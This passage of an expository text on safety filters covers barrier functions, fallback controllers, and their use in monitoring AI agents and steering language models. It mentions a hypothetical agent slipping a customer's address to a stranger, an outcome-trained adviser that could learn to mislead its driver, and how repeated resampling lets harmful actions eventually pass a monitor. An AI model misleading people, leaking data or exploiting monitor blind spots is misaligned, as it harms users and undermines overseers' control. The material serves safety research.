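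Simulation and search both take time, and a result that arrives after the control step has ended is useless. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, avoid most of this work by calculating beforehand which states each of several fallback controllers can recover from. While their wheeled robot drives, a decision module only has to compare the current state with those results and pick a suitable controller. This took 0.028 milliseconds on average. The worst case, which matters more for a safety argument, was 4.13 milliseconds, under a tenth of the control period.

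### Control barrier functions

Full braking is safe for the car but rough on its passengers. A filter can instead look for the safe action closest to the proposal, and a *control barrier function* is the most common way to define which actions count. It is a function *h*(*x*) that is zero or more inside a safe set and negative outside it. At every state in the set, some available action must satisfy this condition:

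d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α *h*(*x*)

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes under the action. The designer picks the rate constant α, which must be positive. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of *h* in place of α*h*.) If α is 1 per second, *h* may fall by no more than its current value per second. *h* is large far from the boundary and may fall quickly there, but the limit tightens as *h* shrinks and reaches zero at the boundary, so the system can't cross.

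The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*ₙₒₘ‖² over the available actions *u*

subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · *f*(*x*, *u*) + α *h*(*x*) ≥ 0

Here *u*ₙₒₘ is the proposed action, ∇*h* is the slope of *h* in each direction, and *f*, in this continuous-time version, gives the state's rate of change. The constraint is the barrier condition written out. For many machines, *f* depends linearly on the action, which makes the problem a *quadratic program*, a type that computers solve quickly and reliably.

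The car's safety value function works as a barrier function, so *h* = gap − *v*²/16. The gap shrinks at *v* metres per second. Braking at *b* m/s² reduces the stopping distance *v*²/16 at a rate of *vb*/8. The condition therefore becomes:

−*v* + *vb*/8 ≥ −α *h*, or *b* ≥ 8 (1 − α *h*/*v*)

At 20 m/s with a gap of 30 metres, *h* is 5. With α at 1 per second, the car must brake at 8 × (1 − 5/20) = 6 m/s² or more. If the nominal policy proposes braking at 7 m/s², the filter passes the action unchanged. If the policy proposes to cruise, the filter substitutes braking at 6 m/s². The switching filter does nothing at this distance, because a car that cruises for one more step can still stop.

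The table shows how hard three filters brake a car at 20 m/s when the nominal policy proposes to hold its speed. The middle filter waits as long as the switching filter before intervening, but then picks the safe action nearest to the proposal. Each row is a separate case, since a car under the barrier filter from the start would already be slower than 20 m/s by the time it was 30 metres away.

| Gap | Switching filter | Nearest safe action | Barrier filter, α = 1 per second |
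|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 35 m | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 30 m | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 26 m | 8 | 4 | 7.6 |

The barrier filter is more restrictive than the other two. It forbids cruising at 20 m/s within 45 metres, although cruising is safe down to 27 metres. A larger rate constant delays the braking. The filter would first act at 29 metres with a constant of 5 per second, and at 65 metres with 0.5 per second. With a control step of 0.1 seconds, the constant must stay below 10 per second, because at 10 the car could use up its whole margin in a single step.

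The safety value function always leaves the filter a solution, since full braking keeps *h* from falling, but a hand-written formula may not. Suppose a designer uses the drivers' rule of staying two seconds behind whatever is in front, so that *h* = gap − 2*v*. At 20 m/s with a gap of 40 metres, *h* is zero, and keeping it from falling takes braking at 10 m/s². The brakes can deliver only 8 m/s², so the optimisation problem has no solution, even though the car could stop with 15 metres to spare. Jäger and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of barrier-function filters, along with the difficulty of finding a valid function.

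### Chatter and how to avoid it

A switching filter tends to chatter because the fallback gains a little margin, the filter returns control to the nominal policy, and that policy immediately uses up the margin. This is why the car that started 28.9 metres from the wall braked, cruised for a step and braked again. A robot whose nominal policy keeps steering it into a corridor wall could keep switching between policies for the length of the corridor.

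Choosing the nearest safe action removes the alternation. From the same start, the car cruises for one step, brakes at about 0.4 m/s² for the next, and then brakes fully until it reaches the wall. It never releases the brakes, but its passengers still feel the jump from 0.4 to 8 m/s². The gentle first braking step also uses up the whole margin, so the car stops touching the wall, and the slightest error in the model would have caused a collision.

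The barrier filter spreads the braking out. If the car cruises up to the 45-metre mark, the required braking starts at zero, builds to about 6.5 m/s² and then eases off. After four seconds the car is some 40 centimetres from the wall, moving at less than half a metre per second. The switching filter would have brought it to the wall in 3.5 seconds, so the smoother braking adds very little time here.

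Borquez and colleagues compared these designs on a simulated blimp that had to fly past spherical obstacles in wind, with a nominal policy that ignored the obstacles. The switching filter was the fastest to compute but used the most abrupt controls. The filter that picked the nearest safe action at the boundary made the flight smoother. Both filters let the blimp clip the obstacles slightly because they reacted a moment late. The filter with a barrier-type condition started correcting earlier and kept the blimp clear of the obstacles throughout, but it needed more computing time per step.

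The rate constant had a large effect on the blimp's route. At 0.75 the blimp took a long, winding route to its goal, and at 4 it passed close to the obstacles. Borquez and colleagues recommend the barrier-type filter with a high constant, but they don't offer a method for calculating the best value, which depends on the system, the nominal policy and how much caution the user wants.

Barrier filters can chatter too. According to Jäger and colleagues, small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can switch the constraint on and off repeatedly, which wears out motors and valves. Another option is to blend the nominal and fallback policies, giving the fallback more weight as danger approaches. But an average of two safe actions may be unsafe. If the nominal policy steers left around a tree and the fallback steers right, an equal blend drives straight into the tree.

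### A test with racing drivers

Some evidence for gentler intervention also comes from people. In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), 83 volunteers used a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals to drive a BMW racing car around the Silverstone circuit, with a slower car to overtake. The average participant could drive but had little or no racing experience.

Failure meant leaving the track or touching the other car. The researchers had no equations for the simulator's physics, so they trained a neural network by trial and error to estimate the action-value function *Q*(*x*, *u*), which scores how safe an action is in the current state. Training took more than three weeks on one graphics card. Their "human-centred" filter then picks the action closest to the driver's own that satisfies

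*Q*(*x*, *u*) ≥ γ *V*(*x*)

where *V*(*x*) is the score of the safest action available and γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. This is the barrier condition for a system that moves in steps. For the braking car with steps of 0.1 seconds, γ = 0.9 corresponds roughly to a rate constant of 1 per second. At 30 metres and 20 m/s, *V* is 5, so the action must score at least 4.5. Cruising scores 3, and the gentlest braking that passes is just under 6 m/s².

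Twenty-nine drivers had this filter. Another 29 had a "last-resort" filter, which did nothing until the estimated value of the state reached zero and then took over completely. The remaining 25 had no filter. Both filters used the same trained network, so they differed only in how they intervened. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes under their group's condition, then five more without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told all the drivers, including those without a filter, that an AI might assist them. Arrows on the screen showed how a filter was changing the driver's steering and pedals.

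The human-centred filter intervened during 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its changes were smaller. They averaged 0.184, compared with 0.305, on a scale where each control runs from −1 to 1. The ride was also less jerky. Drivers with the human-centred filter reported feeling more in control than those with the last-resort filter, and they were more satisfied than either of the other groups. The last-resort group's sense of control fell between the first session and the second.

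The human-centred filter nearly eliminated failures, a clear improvement over having no filter. It also had fewer failures than the last-resort filter, but that difference was not statistically significant. There were no statistically significant differences in collisions. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they didn't train the network to expect a hostile opponent. A filter that assumed the other car might swerve into the driver at any moment would have made overtaking impossible.

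The study shows that drivers prefer small, early corrections to large, late ones, but it can't show whether size or timing mattered more, because the two filters differed in both. A third filter that waited for the boundary and then chose the nearest safe action would have separated the two effects. The last-resort filter's fallback network also wasn't trained to be smooth, so a better fallback might have narrowed the gap. Oh and colleagues warn that drivers may rely on the filter and learn less, and they found no significant improvement in lap times. d'Oleire Uquillas, in *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, suggests that the approach could suit surgical robots and drones, which the study didn't test.

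### Editing compared with projection

*Projection* means finding the nearest safe action, and its closest equivalent in a monitoring protocol is editing. Both are meant to keep the useful part of the nominal policy's proposed action. Unlike editing, projection uses a defined distance between actions and a constraint that the result must satisfy.

For the car, the distance between two actions is the difference in braking. No such measure exists for programs. A command that deletes the folder *backups/old* differs by only four characters from one that deletes *backups*, but the effects are very different. Two programs may also have no line in common and still sort a list of customers in the same way. A trusted model that edits an action therefore has to judge what the task required and keep that part, without a number that measures how far the edited action is from the original.

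An edited action can still make failure certain, even though having a trusted model write it is supposed to make it safe. Suppose the shopping agent, which must bring a cart of ten items under $50 with five removals, proposes to remove the $6 item and send the customer's address to a stranger. A trusted model would cut the second part but probably keep the first, since the customer asked for items to be removed. The edited action would then contain nothing suspicious, but removing the $6 item makes the budget unreachable.

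A projection filter would replace the $6 removal with the nearest one that keeps the budget within reach. If it measures distance by price, it picks the $10 item, which leaves no slack. If it measures distance by how much the customer would miss each item, it might pick something else. The constraint determines which removals are safe, but the designer has to choose how to measure distance. The racing filter also depends on such a choice, since it treats a given change in steering as equal to the same change in braking, although a driver might mind one much more than the other.

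Editing has an advantage when nobody can write down the constraint. A trusted model can recognise that an address does not belong in a message and remove it, without a model of what the stranger would do with it. Operators can also run a second check on the edited version, which at least tests the action that will be executed. If the checker has a model of the task, as in the shop, it can test whether the task can still succeed.

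Either kind of change can also disrupt the plan it was meant to preserve. If an agent asks to delete old files and the editor makes it compress them instead, the agent may take its next step assuming that the disk has more free space than it does. Arrows showed the racing drivers what the filter had changed, and an agent needs the same information in its record of the task.

### Resampling and repeated errors

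Resampling draws another action from the untrusted model, which works well if most of its draws are harmless. Suppose a monitor passes 99% of harmless actions and 5% of harmful ones, and one draw in ten is harmful. If the protocol stops after one draw, a harmful action gets through 0.5% of the time. If it keeps drawing until an action passes, the executed action is harmful 0.56% of the time. Resampling therefore adds little risk and nearly always lets the work continue.

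The same rule fails if most draws are harmful. If nine in ten draws are harmful, a harmful action gets through 4.5% of the time with a single draw, and 31% of the time when draws are repeated until one passes. If every draw is harmful, a harmful action is certain to pass eventually.

Wan and colleagues calculate how fast the risk grows when every candidate is bad. Suppose a test wrongly admits 5% of bad actions. It rejects one bad action with probability 0.95, so if its errors are independent, it rejects *k* of them in a row with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance that it admits at least one is:

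1 − 0.95ᵏ

This probability is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50, even if nobody is trying to beat the test. In the example, a planner proposes something else after each rejection, which is how people normally run such planners.

The chance that a bad action eventually passes the test depends on how the test's errors are related. If a single blind spot covers either all the candidates or none, the chance stays at 5% whether there is one try or 50. If the errors never coincide, the chance is 50% with ten tries and 100% with twenty. Samples from one model on one task tend to be similar, so a monitoring model's errors probably fall somewhere between these cases, but an error rate measured on single actions doesn't show where.

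Drawing a fixed number of actions and executing the least suspicious one doesn't avoid the problem. If the protocol draws ten bad actions and executes the lowest-scoring one only when its score is below the threshold, the chance of harm is again 0.40, because the lowest score is below the threshold whenever any score is.

Operators can reduce the risk that resampling eventually admits a bad action by limiting the number of tries and tightening the test. If they allow ten tries and want at most a 5% chance of admitting a bad action, they can require the test to admit no more than 0.5% of bad actions on each try. The total chance over ten tries is then at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. But a stricter test also rejects more harmless actions, which leads to more resampling.

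### Certifying a set of actions in advance

As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose that the filter certify every action in a set as safe before the policy proposes anything, instead of judging proposals one at a time. The filter then executes a proposal if it belongs to the set and otherwise applies the fallback.

Suppose the car's instruments show a gap of 30 metres and a speed of 20 m/s, with the same possible errors as before, so the worst case is a gap of 29 metres and a speed of 20.5 m/s. From there the car could still stop after one step of accelerating at up to 2.6 m/s², so the certified set runs from full braking to an acceleration of 2.6. If the nominal policy proposes accelerating at 3, the filter will reject the proposal even if the policy repeats it 50 times, and it will also reject 2.9 and 2.8.

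The filter can still be wrong, for example if an instrument's error exceeds its stated limit. But this risk arises only once per step, however many proposals the policy makes, because checking whether a proposal is in the set is arithmetic and adds no further risk.

Wan and colleagues also prove that a safety guarantee covering every possible policy requires limiting the chance that the certified set contains any unsafe action. That chance equals the highest chance that any policy has of getting an unsafe proposal executed. A test with a 5% error rate per action can still produce a set that almost always contains an unsafe action.

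State estimation can also reintroduce repeated errors. If a filter estimates 13 quantities, and each estimate independently falls within its stated range 95% of the time, all 13 are within their ranges at once only 51% of the time. The filter has to use a range that covers all 13 together.

A monitoring model doesn't meet the requirement, because it reads the proposal before it decides. In a sense it defines a set, the actions it would pass, but nobody has worked out what is in that set. An agent can write an enormous number of programs, and even a very accurate monitor would almost certainly pass at least one that is harmful. The guarantee has to cover whichever program the policy picks, and the 5% error rate only describes a typical harmful one.

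The proposal may also include comments and reasons that affect the score, so the same program can pass with one explanation and fail with another. But a monitoring model can evaluate a program that no one anticipated, whereas a certified set contains only actions that the filter's model covers.

### Refusing to act

Refusing an action prevents any harm that action would have done, but it may not be safe, because the system keeps changing while nothing is done. In the equation *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ, *d*ₖ), there is always some control input *u*ₖ, even if it only means that the motors are off.

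In the braking-car example, the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 26 metres, and the nominal policy proposes to hold that speed. If the filter refuses this action and sends no other command, the car still holds its speed, ignoring friction, so refusing the action has the same effect as allowing it. A tenth of a second later, the gap is 24 metres and the car can no longer stop in time.

Software can usually be left waiting more safely than a car can, but not always. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer accounts from an old database to a new one in batches of 1,000. It copies each batch and then deletes it from the old database. The company's website keeps reading the old database until the move is finished. After six batches, the monitor flags the seventh as suspicious and blocks it. The agent stops, and the 6,000 customers already moved can't log in. If the monitor had blocked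 the first batch, the move would only have been delayed.

If the move is stopped halfway, the company can recover by finishing it or undoing it. Most databases support undoing through a *transaction*, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If something interrupts the work, the database restores the earlier state. Refusal within a transaction is therefore close to harmless. But a transaction covers only the database, so it can't recall an email that told customers to use a new password.

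A filter based on model predictive shielding would simulate the first deletion, then simulate the undo procedure, and allow the deletion only if the old database ended up complete. It would repeat this check before every later batch. If the seventh batch failed the check, the filter would run the undo procedure, which it had already tested from the state left by the sixth batch. This requires a reliable simulation, such as a trial run on a copy of both databases, and an undo procedure that can handle customers changing their details during the move.

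Wan and colleagues build this distinction into their definitions. When their filter can't certify any action, it switches to a separate recovery mode whose safety the designers have established beforehand. Doing nothing is allowed only if it is a certified action or part of the recovery plan. Pandya and colleagues make a similar point about language models in the title *From Refusal to Recovery*.

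### Asking a person

Asking a person whether to allow an action blocks it for now but leaves open a later approval, so the system has to stay safe while it waits. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and a remote operator takes two seconds to answer. If the car holds its speed, it covers 40 metres and has 10 left when the answer comes, which is not enough to stop. If it brakes at 4 m/s² while it waits, it is 18 metres from the wall and travelling at 12 m/s when the answer comes, and it needs only 9 metres to stop.

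A person may take minutes or hours to review an agent's action. If the agent has to wait halfway through the database move, 6,000 customers stay locked out until the review is done. A protocol can avoid much of this disruption by asking for approval of the whole move before the first batch, when a delay does little harm. The reviewer then has less evidence about what the agent will do, so the later batches still need a check and an undo procedure.

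An approval can also go out of date. Suppose someone approves deleting an old backup because the new one is intact, but the disk holding the new one fails before the agent acts. The deletion would now destroy the last copy. The protocol should therefore check the state again just before it executes an approved action. Similarly, the operator's permission for the car to hold 20 m/s was sensible when the gap was 50 metres, but two seconds later the car is in a different state.

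## Safety filters tested on language models and agents

Researchers have no equations for what a language model will write or what an agent's commands will lead to, so they have to train a safety filter. Several groups have done so since 2025. Some filter an agent's actions in a simulated world, and others change a model's internal activity as it writes.

### Driving from a written description

Pandya and colleagues, whose web shop supplied the example of the cart with five removals, tested their filter most thoroughly on a driving task. They presented the filter, called ReGuard (short for "recovery guardrail"), at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. ReGuard is itself a language model, a retrained version of Llama with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

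In the simulation, a car moves at a constant 10 m/s along a track with two round obstacles. Every half second, a language model chooses whether to steer left, go straight or steer right. The model receives a paragraph of text describing the situation, for example that the first obstacle is 26.06 metres away at 33.7 degrees to the left.

The true state is the car's position and heading, but ReGuard works from its own encoding of the text. The failure set contains every state in which the car touches an obstacle or leaves the track, and the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge. The monitor and the fallback come from the same network. A language model normally scores each possible next word by how likely it is. Pandya and colleagues retrained the model so that each steering choice's score became its action value *Q*, where a negative value means danger. The monitor reads the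 score of the proposed choice, and the fallback is the choice with the highest score.

Training took 66 hours on one graphics card. ReGuard steered the simulated car and learned from the resulting distances, so nobody had to label actions as safe or unsafe.

The driving version also learned to reach the end of the track. Let *l*(*x*) be a second margin, which is negative until the car reaches the goal. The training update then becomes:

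*Q*(*x*, *u*) = (1 − γ) min { *l*(*x*⁺), *g*(*x*⁺) } + γ min { *g*(*x*⁺), max { *l*(*x*⁺), max over *u*⁺ of *Q*(*x*⁺, *u*⁺) } }

As before, *x*⁺ is the state after action *u*, *g* is the distance to failure and γ is the discount factor. The inner maximum gives a state a good score if the car is at the goal or can still get there. The outer minimum gives it a bad score if the car crashes on the way, even if it later reaches the goal.

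This makes ReGuard stricter than a least-restrictive filter. Its training teaches it to reject any action after which the car could no longer reach the goal, even if the car could still avoid a crash forever by driving in circles. In return, ReGuard can drive the whole course alone. The first test measured how well it did so:

| What chose the steering | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
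| Filter given the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 22.8% | 76.8% |

The remaining runs neither failed nor reached the goal. Even the filter given the exact state failed in 13.2% of runs. If that filter was close to ideal, as Pandya and colleagues assume, most of those runs probably started in positions where the car could not have been saved. In that case, a better filter could have prevented failure in only about 6% of ReGuard's runs.

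The larger models were prompted to act as a safety filter but not trained for the task. GPT-5 flagged 92% of the unsafe actions but approved only 2% of the safe ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama flagged only 5% of the unsafe actions and approved 95% of the safe ones. These results don't show that a current model would need special training, because the models tested are older and GPT-5 had little opportunity to reason.

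Two other guardrails learned from verdicts on single actions. One, trained on verdicts from the filter with the exact state, drove safely to the goal in 81.9% of runs, more than ReGuard. The other, trained on verdicts from a language model, did so in 44.4%. A reliable judge would therefore be enough to train a good driver, but the reliable judge here was a filter that already had the exact state and a solution to the problem.

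### Unsafe actions that ReGuard approved

ReGuard's monitor was much weaker than its driving results suggest. It identified only 56% of unsafe actions and approved the rest. But its judgements of which states were recoverable almost perfectly matched those of the filter given the exact state, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.99 out of 1.

These results are compatible because they are based on different fallbacks. The F1 score compares ReGuard's predictions with what the best available driver could do from each state. The 56% figure depends on what happened when ReGuard's own fallback took over after the action. ReGuard often correctly predicted that the car could still escape, but its fallback then failed to steer the car to safety.

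A safety monitor is supposed to test whether its actual fallback could keep the system safe, but ReGuard's score is closer to a test of whether an ideal fallback could, so its errors are mostly approvals of unsafe actions. It wrongly blocked only about 1% of the actions from which the best driver could have recovered, so it interfered very little, but its approval was not strong evidence of safety. Like other learned critics, ReGuard has no formal guarantee, as Pandya and colleagues acknowledge.

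### A guardrail that can only stop

In the next test, ReGuard filtered the actions of three Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters. The language model drove, and ReGuard took over only when the proposed action had a negative score. The same ReGuard worked with all three models without access to their internals, so in this respect it was independent of the nominal policy, as a safety filter should be.

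Pandya and colleagues compared it with LlamaGuard, a guardrail designed to classify text in chatbot conversations. They retrained LlamaGuard on 200,000 examples from the driving simulation, labelled by whether the next state was a failure. LlamaGuard had no recovery manoeuvre, so it could only stop.

ReGuard gave the highest rate of safe arrivals with every driver. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but mainly because "stopping" ended the simulation before the crash, whereas a real car at 10 m/s would have kept moving. LlamaGuard also did not raise the success rate above the level without a guardrail, since a stopped run never reaches the goal.

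The researchers gave LlamaGuard a better fallback, a model that had driven safely in 81.9% of runs on its own. The success rate still did not rise much, because LlamaGuard switched to the fallback too late.

The track's dimensions show why. Each obstacle has a radius of 10 metres, and the car's turning radius is 12 metres. Suppose the car is 12 metres from the edge of an obstacle and heading for its centre, and the driver proposes to go straight. A monitor that checks only the next state approves, because the car will still be 7 metres away after one step. But from 7 metres the car can no longer turn sharply enough to miss the obstacle. The monitor also approves the next step, because it leaves the car 2 metres short, and raises the alarm only when the driver proposes the step that would hit the obstacle. A correct look-ahead filter would have rejected the first proposal, while the car could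 still turn away in time.

### Eight shopping carts

The shop test had a $50 budget and five removals. The state was again the model's encoding of text, here the contents of the web page. ReGuard chose the removals itself rather than supervising another agent.

One of the carts held seven items costing $469.89. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model first removed the items priced at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. The third removal made failure certain, because the cheapest order the agent could still reach cost $50.99. The agent ended with a bill of $118.98.

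GPT-4o started with the most expensive item and finished at $40.94. ReGuard finished with the same two items but removed the $14.47 item first, which reduced the best margin it could still achieve from $18.54 to $9.06. ReGuard therefore didn't choose the safest action available, although it stayed within budget.

Pandya and colleagues tested the models on only eight carts. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded on seven (87.5%), while the untrained one-billion-parameter model from which ReGuard was made succeeded on five (62.5%). A difference of two carts is weak evidence that the training helped, and the tie with GPT-4o is equally uncertain.

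ReGuard needed 150 hours of training for this one task to tie with GPT-4o, which needed none. Pandya and colleagues suggest that large models may have already learned good recovery strategies for tasks that are common on the web. Shopping is common there, but steering from written angles and distances is not, which may explain why GPT-4o did so badly on the track.

### Advising a driver

In the third experiment, ReGuard no longer controlled the car directly. It wrote a sentence of advice, and a simulated driver, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, decided what to do, so the fallback had to persuade the driver. In one version the driver had no particular personality, and in the other it followed advice only if the advice seemed urgent.

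ReGuard's prompt included the correct manoeuvre, which the filter computed from the exact state, so ReGuard only had to word the advice. When it advised at every step, the ordinary driver's safe arrival rate rose only slightly, from 82.4% with the untrained adviser to 84.9%. The rate for the driver who needed convincing rose from 42.9% to 53.3%.

The researchers also tried ReGuard as a filter that spoke up only when the driver's intended action had too low a score. The comparison here was a driver with no adviser:

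| Driver | Safe arrivals alone | With ReGuard | Failures alone | With ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Needs urgency | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% |

ReGuard intervened in 62.1% of steps with the ordinary driver and 72.4% with the reluctant one. It also learned to word its messages differently for each driver. It wrote to the ordinary driver that steering left would lead towards the goal, while its message to the reluctant driver warned of danger ahead and put "RIGHT" in capitals.

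Unlike a braking filter, an adviser trained on outcomes could learn to mislead the driver. The training rewards any sentence that makes the driver steer safely, whether or not it is true, so exaggerating a danger could score as well as describing it accurately. A real driver who noticed the exaggeration might stop listening. The experiment could not measure this effect over time because its simulated driver was a fixed model.

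### Predicting what a model will write

A filter can also work inside a language model. As the model processes each *token* (a word or part of a word), it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Changing these numbers changes what the model writes next. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) use the latest token's twentieth-layer hidden state as the state of the system.

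BRT-Align is named after the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states that lead to failure within a given time. An existing classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, defines the failure set by estimating the probability that a text is offensive. The margin is 0.5 minus this probability, so a text counts as a failure when the probability is 0.5 or higher.

A small neural network learns a value for each hidden state:

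*V*(*xₜ*) = min { *g*(*xₜ*), *g*(*xₜ₊₁*), …, *g*(*x_T*) }

Here *T* is the end of the response. The monitor raises an alarm if *V* is zero or below. The fallback tries random changes to the hidden state, each no larger than a fixed size, and applies the one with the highest predicted value. The model then continues writing from the altered state, with its parameters unchanged.

The formula has no maximum over actions. It gives the lowest margin the model will reach if nobody intervenes, whereas the safety value function gives the lowest margin under the best possible intervention. A car filter like this would predict only what happens if the driver keeps the present speed. If the car were cruising towards a wall a kilometre away, the filter would predict a crash and take over, even though the driver could safely keep going for most of that distance.

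If the predictions are right, a state with a positive *V* is still safe, since leaving the model alone avoids failure. But a negative *V* doesn't mean failure is unavoidable. Karnik and Bansal call their filter least restrictive because it leaves a response alone when the predicted value is high enough. The term has a stronger meaning in control theory, where the filter also leaves alone any action from which the system could still recover.

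BRT-Align also needs a new value function for each new model, because the language model itself determines the next state. ReGuard, by contrast, could protect different drivers because the track stayed the same. BRT-Align's predictions also assume that the model always picks its most likely next token, while many deployed models choose partly at random.

### How early and how often BRT-Align worked

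Karnik and Bansal tested five open models, from Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters to gpt-oss with 20 billion. They trained one version of the value function with the recursion used for safety filters, and another only on whether the finished response was offensive.

On Llama2-7B, the recursive version detected 98.5% of the responses that would become offensive and passed 75.0% of the others. The simpler version detected 96.0% and passed 84.0%. Two earlier methods were almost useless as monitors in the same test. SaP, which keeps hidden states inside a flat-sided region, flagged nearly everything, and RE-Control, which steers using its own learned value function, flagged almost nothing.

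A false-alarm rate of 25% is high when most responses are harmless. On one of the test sets, about 14% of Llama2-7B's responses were offensive. With that share of offensive responses, only about four in ten of the recursive monitor's alarms would be correct. So many false alarms may be tolerable for a filter that adjusts the text automatically, but people could not review them all.

The recursive version first raised a correct alarm after 7 to 12 tokens on average, depending on the model, and the simpler one after 10 to 29. These figures give the position of the first alarm in the response, not its distance from the first offensive word, although Karnik and Bansal describe the result as anticipating harm 7 to 10 tokens in advance. A monitor that flagged everything would also appear to raise alarms very early, so the measure is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate.

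For steering, they used only prompts to which the unmodified model had given an offensive response. The table shows how often each method produced a response that the classifier accepted, with the recursive version of BRT-Align:

| Model | BRT-Align | SaP | RE-Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 85% | 12% | 33% |
| Llama2-7B | 73% | 19% | 48% |
| Ministral-8B | 69% | 22% | 38% |
| Falcon-7B | 54% | 30% | 17% |
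| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 40% | 40% |

These rescues also confirm that many of the flagged states were recoverable. BRT-Align was faster than the other two methods, but its responses were less related to the prompts. In one example, the unsteered model completed a question with a violent scenario, while the steered model produced a harmless but hardly useful question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

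The same classifier supplied the training signal and graded the results, so a high score shows that BRT-Align learned to satisfy the classifier, but not necessarily to prevent harm. On a set of 3,000 prompts designed to extract harmful instructions, the classifier rated 96% to 99.6% of the unsteered responses safe. It screens for offensive language, so it could easily pass dangerous instructions written politely. Karnik and Bansal note that their framework could use other classifiers and that it does not yet cover misinformation or encouragement of self-harm.

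### Barriers in the hidden state

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) apply control barrier functions to hidden states. Their method, BarrierSteer, trains small networks to give a positive number to hidden states from safe responses and a negative number to those from unsafe ones. The safe set is the region where every network outputs zero or more. These networks are the monitor, and the fallback is the smallest change to the hidden state that meets the barrier condition.

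Each training label applies to a whole response, so if a response eventually becomes harmful, every hidden state in it counts as unsafe, including those for its harmless first words. This lets the networks learn early signs of harm without a recursion over time. It also makes some labels misleading, because a harmful and a harmless response can begin the same way.

Designers can train a separate barrier for each kind of harm and combine them. For barriers *b*₁ to *b_K*, the combined barrier is:

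*B* = −(1/κ) ln ( e^(−κ*b*₁) + … + e^(−κ*b_K*) )

This smooth function never exceeds the smallest of the individual values, so the approximation is conservative, and it stays close to that value when κ is large. For example, if κ is 100 and 14 barriers all equal 0.02, every barrier is satisfied, but *B* is about −0.006, so the filter steers anyway.

To test this idea, Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers, each on a different category of harmful prompt. On a test covering all 14 categories, the unmodified Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful responses 22.8% of the time. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, despite being trained on only one category, and the combined barrier reduced it to 0.9%.

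The main experiment used prompts written to make a model produce harmful text despite its safety training. Nine kinds of attack supplied the training data, and the test prompts concerned harmful behaviours that the barriers had not encountered. A tenth attack, which adapts to the defended model, appeared only in the test. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after steering:

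| Model | Nine standard attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 |

The standard attacks almost stopped working, but the adaptive attack still succeeded often against three of the four models. Gemma's result also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. A defender who looked only at the first column would greatly overestimate the protection.

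The models kept most of their other abilities. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed for three models and fell by less than two points for Ministral. However, Qwen's score on the mathematics test GSM8K fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. The score was almost the same when the steering was a tenth as strong, and three other steering methods produced a similar drop, so the barrier itself may not be the cause.

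Stronger steering improves the defence at a cost, as these results for Qwen show:

| Steering strength α | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 57% | 28% | 56% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 29% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 3% | 77% | 38% |

At the highest setting, the model refused more than three-quarters of the harmless prompts. Tran and colleagues used 0.01 in their main comparison, giving up some protection to keep the model useful.

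A larger α makes BarrierSteer push the hidden state back more strongly, although in the car's barrier filter it delayed the braking. BarrierSteer acts when the hidden state has already crossed the learned boundary and left the safe set, where *h* is negative. There, the same condition requires *h* to rise, and to rise faster for a larger α.

Steering still works after the hidden state crosses the boundary because the harmful response is usually still unwritten, and the next tokens can change its direction. Under the paper's assumptions, its theorem guarantees that steering moves the hidden state back towards the learned safe set. The theorem assumes the filter can set the next hidden state directly, and it doesn't predict how the model will respond several tokens later. Tran and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on the barriers capturing the intended meaning of safety and that it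 does not give a strict worst-case limit on the text.

### Keeping a margin from the boundary

Barrier filters may let a system come arbitrarily close to failure, where a small error in the model can make it fail. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (October 2026), Singh, Singh and colleagues designed a filter that keeps the system a fixed distance from failure. They treat an idealised version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as a continuous dynamical system in which the network's depth represents time.

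The state contains the positions of all the tokens inside this idealised network. A classifier scores the last token for toxicity, and the clearance *h* is an allowed limit minus that score. The filter can change only the first token, so it affects *h* indirectly, much as a car's brakes affect the gap to the wall only by changing the speed.

To maintain a clearance of at least ε, the filter uses a penalty that grows without limit as *h* falls towards ε:

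*W*(*h*) = ln ( *h* / (*h* − ε) )

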